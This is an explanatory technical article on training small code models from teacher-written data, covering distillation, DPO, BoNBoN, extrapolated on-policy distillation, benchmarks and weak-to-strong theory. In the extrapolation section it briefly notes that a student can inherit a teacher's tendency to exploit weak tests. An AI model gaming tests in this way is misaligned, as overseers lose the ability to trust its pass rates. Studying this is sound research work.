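# Reward-free and preference-based alignment of code models: what a smaller model can learn from teacher-generated data

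## How small code models are trained, and who writes their training data

A code model is a language model that writes or edits computer programs in response to a request in ordinary language. The most capable ones run in data centres, and many of their owners sell access without releasing the models. Small code models have roughly one to fifteen billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Anyone can download many of them, run them on a single graphics card and train them further. For example, in *CodeUltraFeedback*, Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024) put a seven-billion-parameter model through two further stages of training on one card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

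Developers often do this extra training with material from a larger model, such as solutions it wrote or scores it gave to other models' solutions. The larger model is called the teacher, the small one is called the student, and the practice is called distillation. It is inexpensive and works well enough to have become routine. It is less clear whether the student can become better than its teacher, what happens to the teacher's mistakes, and whether the student could have written equally useful material for itself.

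### From base model to aligned model

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) in a very large body of text and code. This kind of training alone can teach a model to solve some programming problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, trained OpenAI's GPT models further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. They called the result Codex and tested it on HumanEval, 164 short Python problems they had written by hand. The 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt at each. GPT-3, without the extra training, solved none.

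A base model continues a text, though, and the most likely continuation of a request is not always a good answer to it. Developers address this with instruction tuning, which *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) describes as supervised fine-tuning on pairs of an instruction and a response. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or demonstration training, means training a model to reproduce a given solution token by token. Instruction tuning can raise scores substantially. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of five small models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests. The instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B solved 55% of the problems, compared with 32% for its base model. For CodeLlama-7B, the figures were 32% and 2%. Some of CodeLlama's gain must come from the form of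 its answers rather than better programming, since the same base model solved 44% of MBPP+, another set of basic Python problems.

Alignment, which usually comes last, is further training toward answers that a person, a test or another model has marked as better. For code, "better" can mean correct, readable, efficient or secure. Sivapiran and Uddin's example of a misaligned answer is a function that writes users' passwords to a plain text file. The order of the stages is a convention. Sivapiran and Uddin aligned every model twice, once from the base version and once from the instruction-tuned version, and both times they did demonstration training on the preferred answers before the preference stage.

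Every training stage after the base model needs examples, and examples from people are expensive. Wei and colleagues mention that Meta used 10 million human-annotated examples in the instruction tuning of Llama 3. They say the cost of such work is why so many developers train on the outputs of stronger models, which the owners' terms of service may forbid. Developers are also drawn to the quality of these outputs. Weyssow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate answers from 14 models on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 3.98, GPT-3.5 averaged 3.69, and WizardCoder-33B, a strong open model of the time, averaged 3.39. GPT-3.5 was not a neutral judge of its own answers, so its 3.69 is somewhat suspect, but GPT-4-Turbo's lead does not have that problem.

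### One task, four signals

Training data can differ in what it contains and in who wrote it, and discussions of distillation often run the two together. A small task helps to keep them apart. Problem 58 in HumanEval asks for a function, `common`, that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Here is a correct solution, followed by a subtly wrong one:

```python
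def common(l1, l2):
    return sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))

def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, found an error in a program ChatGPT wrote to return the elements two lists share, in sorted order. The program sorts the shared elements and then passes them through a set, a data structure that keeps no order. The error is easy to miss because the output is sometimes still sorted. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], both this program and a correct one return [2, 3], because Python happens to store very small numbers in order. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the correct program returns [1, 6, 8] and ChatGPT's returns [8, 1, 6]. None of HumanEval's own tests exposed the error.

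A developer could turn this task into a training record in at least four ways.

| Signal | What the record holds | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The request and the correct program | Raises the probability of each token of that program |
| Preference pair | The request, the correct program marked as chosen and the wrong one marked as rejected | Raises the chosen program's probability relative to the rejected one's |
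| Test result | The request, an attempt by the student, and whether it passed | Makes passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely |
| Teacher's token probabilities | The request, a program, and the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each position (after `return`, say, 0.8 for `sorted` and 0.15 for `list`) | Moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's |

These records differ greatly in how much information they contain. A test result is a single yes or no for a whole program. The preference pair shows the student a mistake as well as a solution, but its label covers the entire program and doesn't identify the last line as the location of the error. The demonstration doesn't show the mistake at all. Token probabilities are the most detailed, since they show how much weight the teacher gave each alternative at every step.

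*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) identifies demonstrations, preference judgments and verifiable outcomes as the sources of supervision in existing alignment methods. Distillation research adds the teacher's token probabilities, which developers can use only if they are disclosed. The owner of a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through the owner's service, usually does not disclose them, so developers with a closed teacher mostly work with its written solutions and judgments.

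### Who wrote the record

None of the four signals determines who wrote the program. A demonstration, for example, may be written by a teacher, the student itself, or people. If a teacher wrote it, training on it is off-policy distillation, in which the student learns from text that it did not produce and perhaps never would have. If the student wrote it, a verifier (a check, usually a set of tests run on the code) throws out the failures. Wei and colleagues' SelfCodeAlign builds its data this way. As an example of data written by people, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected 19,000 pairs for *SWE-bench*, each consisting of a reported software problem and the change that a human programmer made to fix it, and trained two CodeLlama models on the changes.

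A single record can also have more than one author. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the program and the teacher scores each token. Corrected data start from a faulty attempt and add a repair. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can debug by giving them a problem, an incorrect program, the test it failed and the feedback from that failure, and asking for a working program. The same format works equally well for training. For `common`, the record would hold the wrong program above, a message that it returned [8, 1, 6] where the test expected [1, 6, 8], and a repair that changes the last line to `return shared`. The repair might come from a teacher, the student on a second try, or a person.

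Preference pairs also require someone or something to judge which answer is better. Sivapiran and Uddin had each model write several answers to each task along with tests, then took one passing answer at random as chosen and one failing answer as rejected. For each task, Weyssow and colleagues took answers from four models in a pool of 14 and used GPT-3.5's ratings to determine the winners. Both teams then trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct with the same method. If their results differ, the cause could be who wrote the answers, who judged them, or what "better" meant. Useful comparisons change either the answers' author or the preference signal and keep the other the same.

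The choice of verifier also matters, because the wrong version of `common` passes HumanEval's original tests. If those were the only tests used, it could enter a dataset as a demonstration or even as the chosen response in a preference pair.

### What "reward-free" and "preference-based" mean

Much of the code literature sorts methods by whether they are "reward-free", a term that is easy to misunderstand. It comes from a contrast with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model on preference pairs to score answers, then train the language model to earn high scores, typically with proximal policy optimization (PPO). Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, call this family reward-based. Their leading example of a reward-free method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the reward model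 and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, as measured against a frozen reference model. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, likewise define reward-free as having no explicit reward model and describe DPO as "reward-free preference alignment".

So DPO is both reward-free and preference-based. Demonstration training is also reward-free, because it has no reward model, but it doesn't use preferences. "Reward-Free" in Sivapiran and Uddin's title refers to DPO and a second method, BoNBoN, both of which learn from pairs of better and worse answers.

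"Preference-based" describes the training data, and "reward-free" describes the training method. Preference pairs can be used to train a reward model, or used directly in DPO, which doesn't need one. A reward can also be learned without preferences. Wiliński and colleagues derive an explicit reward from demonstrations alone, by training a small classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers.

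Reinforcement learning from test results fits the scheme badly. The model attempts problems and earns a reward when its code passes the tests. Xu and colleagues point out that a separate reward model is unnecessary when a ground-truth reward exists, as it does here. The method could therefore be called reward-free in a literal sense, but its full name is less confusing because training uses rewards throughout.

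### Pass@1 and pass@k

Most results about code models come down to one kind of number. A program counts as correct if it passes every test for its problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves with at least one of k attempts. Drawing exactly k programs per problem gives a noisy figure, so in the Codex work Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n (they used 200), counted the number c that passed, and calculated for each problem

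$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

before averaging over all problems. The fraction is the chance that k programs, picked at random from the n, are all wrong.

If a model writes `common` ten times and three versions pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.3. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs out of ten and 21 ways to pick five wrong ones, which gives 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased. If all ten attempts at a second problem fail, its score is zero for every k, and the averages over the two problems are 0.15 for pass@1 and 0.46 for pass@5.

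Pass@k matters for students because training can raise pass@1 substantially just by making a model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally. If the student has learned something new, pass@k at a large k should rise too. Reliability alone leaves much room for improvement, since Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

Small differences in either number mean little. On a set of 164 problems, each problem is worth 0.6 percentage points. By the standard formula for sampling error, a model with a true success rate of 65% would usually score between 58% and 72% on different sets of that size. Scores also depend on sampling settings. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied a model's attempts are, was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

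### The main benchmarks

HumanEval+ keeps HumanEval's 164 problems and raises the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 764. Liu and colleagues, who built it, found that the added tests lowered the pass@k scores of the 26 models they tested by as much as 19 to 29%, depending on k. Two open 34-billion-parameter models scored below ChatGPT on HumanEval but above it on HumanEval+.

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records the date of each, so that testers can use only problems newer than a model's training data. By May 2024 it had 511 problems, the oldest from May 2023. Jain and colleagues found that some models did well on HumanEval but poorly on LiveCodeBench. Most of these were fine-tuned open models, so a student model's good HumanEval score, in particular, may reflect training data that resemble HumanEval.

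SWE-bench tasks require more than writing a single function. The benchmark has 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects, and a model must change the project's code so that the tests pass. In Jimenez and colleagues' first trial, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset, was 80.9% by early 2026, and explains why the company stopped reporting that score. Its reviewers examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about one in six of the whole subset. Every leading model they tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details from memory. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor but withdrew the recommendation on July 8, 2026, as The Stack's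 *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken.

CODAL, which Weyssow and colleagues created as part of CodeUltraFeedback, has 500 tasks and measures aspects of quality that tests cannot. A language model judges each answer on one of five qualities: instruction following, explanation, efficiency, readability or style. Sivapiran and Uddin, who use GPT-3.5 as the judge, compared the judge's ratings with a human annotator's on 200 tasks. The two agreed 85% of the time when ratings up to three points apart on a ten-point scale counted as agreement, with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.64. When only a one-point difference was allowed, kappa fell to 0.38. CODAL can detect large changes in quality but is poor at detecting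 small ones.

### Early teacher-written datasets

The first well-known datasets of this kind date from 2023. Their teachers were models such as GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since surpassed, but later datasets still draw on these early ones. One of the first was Code Alpaca, a public collection of machine-written coding instructions. *WizardCoder* (2023) describes the next step, Code Evol-Instruct, in which a language model rewrites the Code Alpaca tasks into harder ones over several rounds. A rewritten task might require a solution that runs faster or uses less memory, or include faulty code to mislead the solver. The developers then fine-tuned existing code models on the resulting data.

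A dataset made by rewriting old tasks stays close to those tasks. For OSS-Instruct, the method behind the Magicoder models, Wei and colleagues drew on a wider source by having GPT-3.5-Turbo turn random snippets of existing code into tasks.

Students trained on teacher-written data did well for their size. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, a Magicoder model with 6.7 billion parameters solved 70.7% of HumanEval+, compared with 81.7% for GPT-4-Turbo. OctoCoder, a 16-billion-parameter model trained on human-written GitHub changes and conversations, solved 32.9%. The gap between Magicoder and OctoCoder exaggerates the benefit of teacher-written data, because they started from different base models. When Wei and colleagues trained a newer base model, CodeQwen1.5-7B, on the same kind of data as OctoCoder, it solved 50.6%.

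Weyssow and colleagues drew the 10,000 tasks of CodeUltraFeedback from an Evol-Instruct dataset derived from Code Alpaca, and CODAL's 500 tasks are a selection from those 10,000. A student trained on the same Evol-Instruct data may therefore have seen some of CODAL's tasks before the judge scores it.

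## What theory says about matching and exceeding a teacher

Each training method minimizes or maximizes a number called its objective. The optimum is the student that would achieve the best possible value of the objective, given unlimited data and the ability to represent any set of probabilities. Real students fall short of the optimum, partly because they are small, but it shows what training moves them toward and whether that target is better than the teacher.

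In the formulas below, $x$ is a request, $y$ is a complete program, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model writes $y$ in response to $x$. The subscripts $S$, $T$ and $\text{ref}$ stand for the student, the teacher and the reference model.

### Demonstration training

A teacher gives some probability to every program it might write. In its ideal form, demonstration training minimizes

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_{y}\pi_T(y\mid x)\,\log \pi_S(y\mid x).$$

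The full sum has a term for every possible program, so it can't be computed directly. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (Cui and Pei, 2026) describes the standard shortcut, which is to sample one program $y^*$ from the teacher and minimize $-\log \pi_S(y^*\mid x)$. Averaged over many samples, this loss approaches the full sum.

For each request, the sum splits into two parts:

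$$-\sum_{y}\pi_T\log\pi_S \;=\; -\sum_{y}\pi_T\log\pi_T \;+\; \sum_{y}\pi_T\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_S}.$$

The first part depends only on the teacher, so training can't change it. The second is the forward KL, which measures the gap between teacher and student, averaged over the teacher's outputs. It is zero when the two models give every program the same probability and positive otherwise, so the optimal student copies the teacher's distribution exactly.

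That copy includes the teacher's errors. Suppose the teacher answers the `common` task with the correct program 80% of the time and with the version that loses the sorted order 20% of the time. The optimal student also writes the faulty version 20% of the time, so its pass@k equals the teacher's for every k.

More data can reduce the effect of a teacher's random errors but not its systematic ones. Cui and Pei work this out exactly for linear regression, where the student fits a straight-line rule to a teacher's noisy numerical answers. The student's expected squared error has three terms: the teacher's systematic deviation from the truth, a term proportional to the random noise in the teacher's answers, and noise in the test data. Averaging k teacher answers to each question divides the second term by k and leaves the first unchanged. Programs can't be averaged like numbers, so the nearest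 equivalent is to collect several programs for each request. This gives the student a more accurate picture of what the teacher tends to write, including its recurring mistakes.

### On-policy distillation

For on-policy distillation the loss, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, write it, is the reverse KL, averaged over the programs that the student writes and the teacher scores:

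$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\big[\log\pi_S(y\mid x)-\log\pi_T(y\mid x)\big].$$

Reverse KL is also zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so it has the same optimum as demonstration training. Forward KL penalizes a student most for neglecting programs that the teacher writes often, while reverse KL penalizes it most for writing programs that the teacher would hardly ever write. A student too small to copy the teacher exactly will therefore learn a different distribution under each loss.

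Suppose the student has written `return` and assigns probability 0.5 each to `sorted` and `list` as the next token, while the teacher assigns them 0.8 and 0.2. If the student generates `sorted`, the token's score is log(0.8/0.5), or about +0.47. If it generates `list`, the score is log(0.2/0.5), or about −0.92. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, both scores are zero and the student has nothing more to learn from the teacher about this choice. If the teacher assigned the higher probability to a faulty continuation, the same training would make the student more likely to produce it.

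Yang and colleagues point out that the student gets a score for every token, on text like what it will write when deployed. This is a reason to expect faster learning, but it doesn't change the optimum.

### Deriving DPO

DPO has a different optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose a reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good a program is. For each request, the student should maximize

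$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the KL term measures how far the student has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

The first step is to solve this exactly. Define a new distribution that takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by an amount that grows with the reward:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

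The normalizer $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. The first term does not depend on the student $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the optimum.

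The formula for $r$ also gives the second step, because just as a reward determines a model, any model compared with a reference implies a reward. This reward, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward, is high for programs that the model favours more than the reference does. It would be useless on its own, because computing it requires $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible programs.

The third step removes $Z(x)$. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of preferences, a labeller picks answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Both answers respond to the same request, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction cancels it.

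What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can calculate. Write $\Delta(y)=\log\pi_S(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for how far the student has raised a program's log-probability above the reference model's. Asking the student to make the observed preferences as likely as possible then gives the DPO loss:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

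Each training step pushes harder on pairs that the student currently ranks the wrong way round.

The optimum depends on the reference model, $\beta$ and the labeller, but not on the teacher's own programs. For example, if the reference model writes each of the two versions of `common` half the time and the labeller prefers the correct one in 90% of comparisons, the odds of 9 to 1 imply a reward gap of log 9. With $\beta=1$, the optimal student writes the correct version 90% of the time, and with $\beta=0.5$ the odds square to 81 to 1, or about 99%. If the labeller is fooled and prefers the faulty version in 70% of comparisons, the optimal student at $\beta=0.5$ writes the correct version only about 15% of the time, compared with 50% for the reference model.

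A teacher that judges programs better than it writes them could therefore train a student past its own level with its labels, while one that writes well but judges poorly could leave the student below that level. It also matters which model wrote the answers, because the pairs must cover the programs that the student is likely to write. When another model wrote them, Rafailov and colleagues advise training the reference model on the chosen answers first, so the student has already moved toward that other model before DPO begins.

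The derivation fits code badly when tests determine the preferences. People sometimes change their minds when comparing two answers, but a fixed set of tests always ranks the passing program higher. A preference with probability one implies an infinite reward gap, so the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two programs grows, and no finite gap minimizes it, whatever the value of $\beta$. The KL penalty was supposed to limit the gap, but in practice the limit depends on when training ends.

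### BoNBoN and falling probabilities

BoNBoN, the other preference method that Sivapiran and Uddin tried on code, trains a student to produce on its first attempt the kind of answer that best-of-n sampling would select. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a model and keeps the best, which improves results without training but takes n times the compute. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that the best of n beats a single answer from the original model with probability n/(n+1), which is 89% for n = 8. No other distribution at the same distance from the original model has a win rate as much as one percentage point higher.

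Their loss has two terms. One is demonstration training on the best answer, $y_b$. The other compares it with the worst, $y_m$, using the loss of a DPO relative known as IPO:

$$-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_S(y_b)\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_S(y_b)}{\pi_S(y_m)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_m)}-\frac{1}{2\beta_n}\right)^{2}\right].$$

The number $1/(2\beta_n)$ is the average gap between best and worst that the best-of-n distribution would produce. It equals $(n-1)\big(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac{1}{n-1}\big)$, so a developer who has chosen n has no penalty strength to tune. The best-of-n distribution is an optimum of both terms.

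The proof assumes that no two answers tie. A pass-or-fail verdict breaks this assumption because all passing programs tie for best. The target still makes sense for code. If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts and the tests are perfect, the best of eight attempts is correct with probability 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The optimal student's pass@1 would equal the original model's pass@8.

BoNBoN needs the first term because, as Gui and colleagues found, the comparison alone can improve while both answers become less likely, as long as the worse one falls further. DPO has the same weakness. Suppose the student starts as a copy of the reference model and assigns probability 0.4 to the chosen program, 0.4 to the rejected one and 0.2 to everything else. After some training, these probabilities are 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78. The chosen program is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so the loss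 has improved (from 0.69 to 0.58 at $\beta=0.1$). But the student writes the chosen program half as often as before, and nobody has labelled most of what it now writes.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and show that it happens even when a model is trained with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as little as 0.03. This was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as "yes" in lower case. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

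Their explanation is geometric. A model stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and a token becomes likely when the model's internal state points the same way as its vector. Training on a pair moves the state in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the small remainder may point toward a third token. For longer answers, similarity between the model's internal states on the two answers has the same effect.

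This is a worry for code, where the best training pairs seem to be a correct program and a near miss. The two versions of `common`, for example, share most of their text. However, Razin and colleagues didn't test code, and they found that overlap in wording poorly predicted which pairs cause the problem. Their own score, which uses the model's internal states, predicted this well. Removing the pairs that scored as too similar prevented the fall in refusals, and worked better than adding a demonstration term like BoNBoN's.

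### Extrapolating past the teacher

On-policy distillation stops at the teacher, but Yang and colleagues found that a small change to its objective moves the optimum further. They start from the negative of the reverse KL, which training maximizes, and add and subtract the log-probability under any reference model:

$$\begin{aligned}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_T)&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\big[\log\pi_T-\log\pi_S\big]\\&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\big[(\log\pi_T-\log\pi_{\text{ref}})-(\log\pi_S-\log\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]\\&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).\end{aligned}$$

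The last line has the same form as the objective at the start of the DPO derivation. On-policy distillation is therefore reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where the reward is $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $\beta$ is 1. The reward is high for programs to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does.

Nothing requires reward and penalty to have equal weight. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor $\lambda$. The closed-form solution from the DPO derivation then gives the new optimum:

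$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\lambda\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)=\pi_T(y\mid x)^{\lambda}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}.$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the results must still be divided by their sum, a step that Yang and colleagues omit from their printed version. The optimum is the reference model at $\lambda=0$ and the teacher at $\lambda=1$. For $\lambda>1$, it lies past the teacher in the direction away from the reference model.

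Suppose a task has one correct and one wrong program. The reference model writes the correct one with probability 0.5 and the teacher with probability 0.8. With $\lambda=1.25$, the correct program gets a weight of 0.8^1.25 × 0.5^−0.25, or about 0.900, and the wrong one gets 0.2^1.25 × 0.5^−0.25, or about 0.159. Dividing by their sum gives the student a 0.85 probability of writing the correct program, which is higher than the teacher's. If the teacher instead writes the correct program with probability 0.2, the same calculation gives 0.15, so the student does worse than the teacher.

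| Reference model, chance of correct program | Teacher | Optimum at λ = 1.25 | Optimum at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The last two rows show that the direction of change matters more than whether the teacher is right. Extrapolation helps if the teacher moved toward correct programs more than away from them. A teacher that is usually wrong therefore still produces a better student if it is wrong less often than the reference model, while one that is usually right but has dropped from 0.9 to 0.8 produces a worse student.

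That is plausible when the teacher is the reference model after reinforcement learning from test results. If the teacher reached the optimum of that training, the formulas above imply that the extrapolated student is the model the same training would have produced with a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$ instead of $\beta$. In effect, the student continues the teacher's training, including any tendency the teacher learned to exploit weak tests.

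The argument is weaker when the teacher and reference model are unrelated. If a large teacher trains a small student, and the reference model is the student's starting point, then $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ mixes what the teacher learned in training with every other difference between the two models. Yang and colleagues recommend using the teacher from before reinforcement learning as the reference, if the developer has a copy. Developers with a closed teacher don't have that copy and usually can't get the teacher's probabilities, so they can't use this method.

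Noise also limits how large $\lambda$ can be in practice, because training estimates the reward from the tokens the student samples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* that extrapolation adds a noise term proportional to $(\lambda-1)^2$, which in general doesn't vanish even when the student has caught up with the teacher. Raising $\lambda$ from 1.25 to 1.5 quadruples that term, and Yang and colleagues saw training become unstable at 1.5. Li and colleagues propose extrapolating the models' internal states instead, which removes this source of noise.

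### Averaging the errors of several teachers

A student can also surpass its teachers if it has several and they make different mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study a student that learns from the mixed output of many experts. They first prove that mixing alone is not enough. At the optimum of demonstration training, the student reproduces the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected score is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best expert's.

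A student trained on many experts can outperform them when it samples at a low temperature, because it then almost always gives its most probable answer, which is the one with the highest average probability across the experts. Suppose three teachers face the same problem. Each writes the correct program 40% of the time and its own particular wrong program the other 60%. A student that imitates all three equally writes the correct program 40% of the time and each wrong program 20% of the time. With normal sampling, it does no better than its teachers. At a very low temperature it almost always succeeds, while each teacher would almost always fail.

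If the three share a single mistake, the student puts 40% of its probability on the correct answer and 60% on the mistake, and at a low temperature it always fails. The argument therefore holds only if the errors are at least partly independent. The errors of code models trained on the same public repositories, or on one another's outputs, may well lack that independence.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a version with one expert, who usually gives the best answer but sometimes picks one at random. Sampling from the student at a low temperature removes the random errors. This result has little relevance to language-model teachers, because a developer can get the same benefit without a student by lowering the teacher's temperature.

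Zhang and colleagues trained chess models with 50 million parameters on games by human players below a certain rating, then estimated each model's rating from matches against a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached about 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass those players. The researchers suggest this was because the stronger players' moves were too alike. That dataset did score lowest on their measure of variety, but three datasets are weak evidence of a cause. They also state that removing errors from answers isn't evidence of new reasoning.

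Voting is harder to apply to programs than to chess moves. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, so votes for the best one add up, but thousands of different texts implement `common` correctly, so votes for correct behaviour are split among them. A low temperature counts votes one token at a time, not by what the whole program does. The proofs also assume that the experts all answer the same kinds of requests equally often. Without that assumption, a student can also beat its teachers by simply imitating their data. Suppose one teacher solves 90% of database problems and 30% of graphics problems, and another does the reverse. Each solves 60% of an even mixture, but if each answers only the requests it is good at, 90% of the data are correct, and a student that imitates the data beats both teachers on the mixture.

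In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways a model can surpass the sources of its training data: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Using simulated experts who each know part of a body of facts, they find that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model do this.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Research on weak-to-strong generalization studies how a student can outperform a single weaker teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found this effect widely in language models. Code distillation usually goes the other way, from a large teacher to a small student, but a new small model can be better than the older model that wrote its training data.

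All these theories require the student to copy its teacher imperfectly. A student at the optimum of demonstration training has copied all of the teacher's errors, so it can only improve on the teacher by failing to learn some of them. The theories therefore have to explain why a student would fail to learn the errors but still learn the rest.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain how a student can outperform its teacher in classification. They assume that inputs with wrong labels have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text, and that the student usually treats neighbours alike. To apply this loosely to code, suppose a teacher fails to sort the output of `common` for one in ten phrasings of the request. A student that treats all ten phrasings as the same task can't reproduce the fault without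 getting the other nine wrong, so training favours the correct program for all ten. If the teacher fails to sort the output for every phrasing, there are no correct neighbours and the student learns the fault.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) restates the conditions: wrong labels need enough correct neighbours, the student must fit the teacher's labels well overall, and it must rarely treat neighbours differently. The last condition depends on what the student already knows. Lang and colleagues describe a teacher that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can learn those two rules perfectly and nothing else, while one that starts from a good representation of sentence meaning outperforms them.

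For students that fit a linear rule by least squares, the result is exact. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split the teacher's error $e$ into a part that the student is able to represent, $e_{\parallel}$, and a part that it isn't, $e_{\perp}$. If $A$ is the error that the student would have with perfect labels, then

$$\text{student's error}=A+\|e_{\parallel}\|^2,\qquad \text{teacher's error}-\text{student's error}=\|e_{\perp}\|^2-A.$$

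The student inherits every teacher error it can represent, so it beats the teacher only if the errors it can't represent outweigh the parts of the correct solution it can't represent. In principle, even a student less capable than its teacher could do this, but limited capacity increases both quantities. The teacher's accuracy alone also doesn't determine whether the student will do better. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teacher's average squared error is 5, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) likewise links the gain to how much the trained student still disagrees with its teacher, and suggests that the pattern should hold beyond regression.

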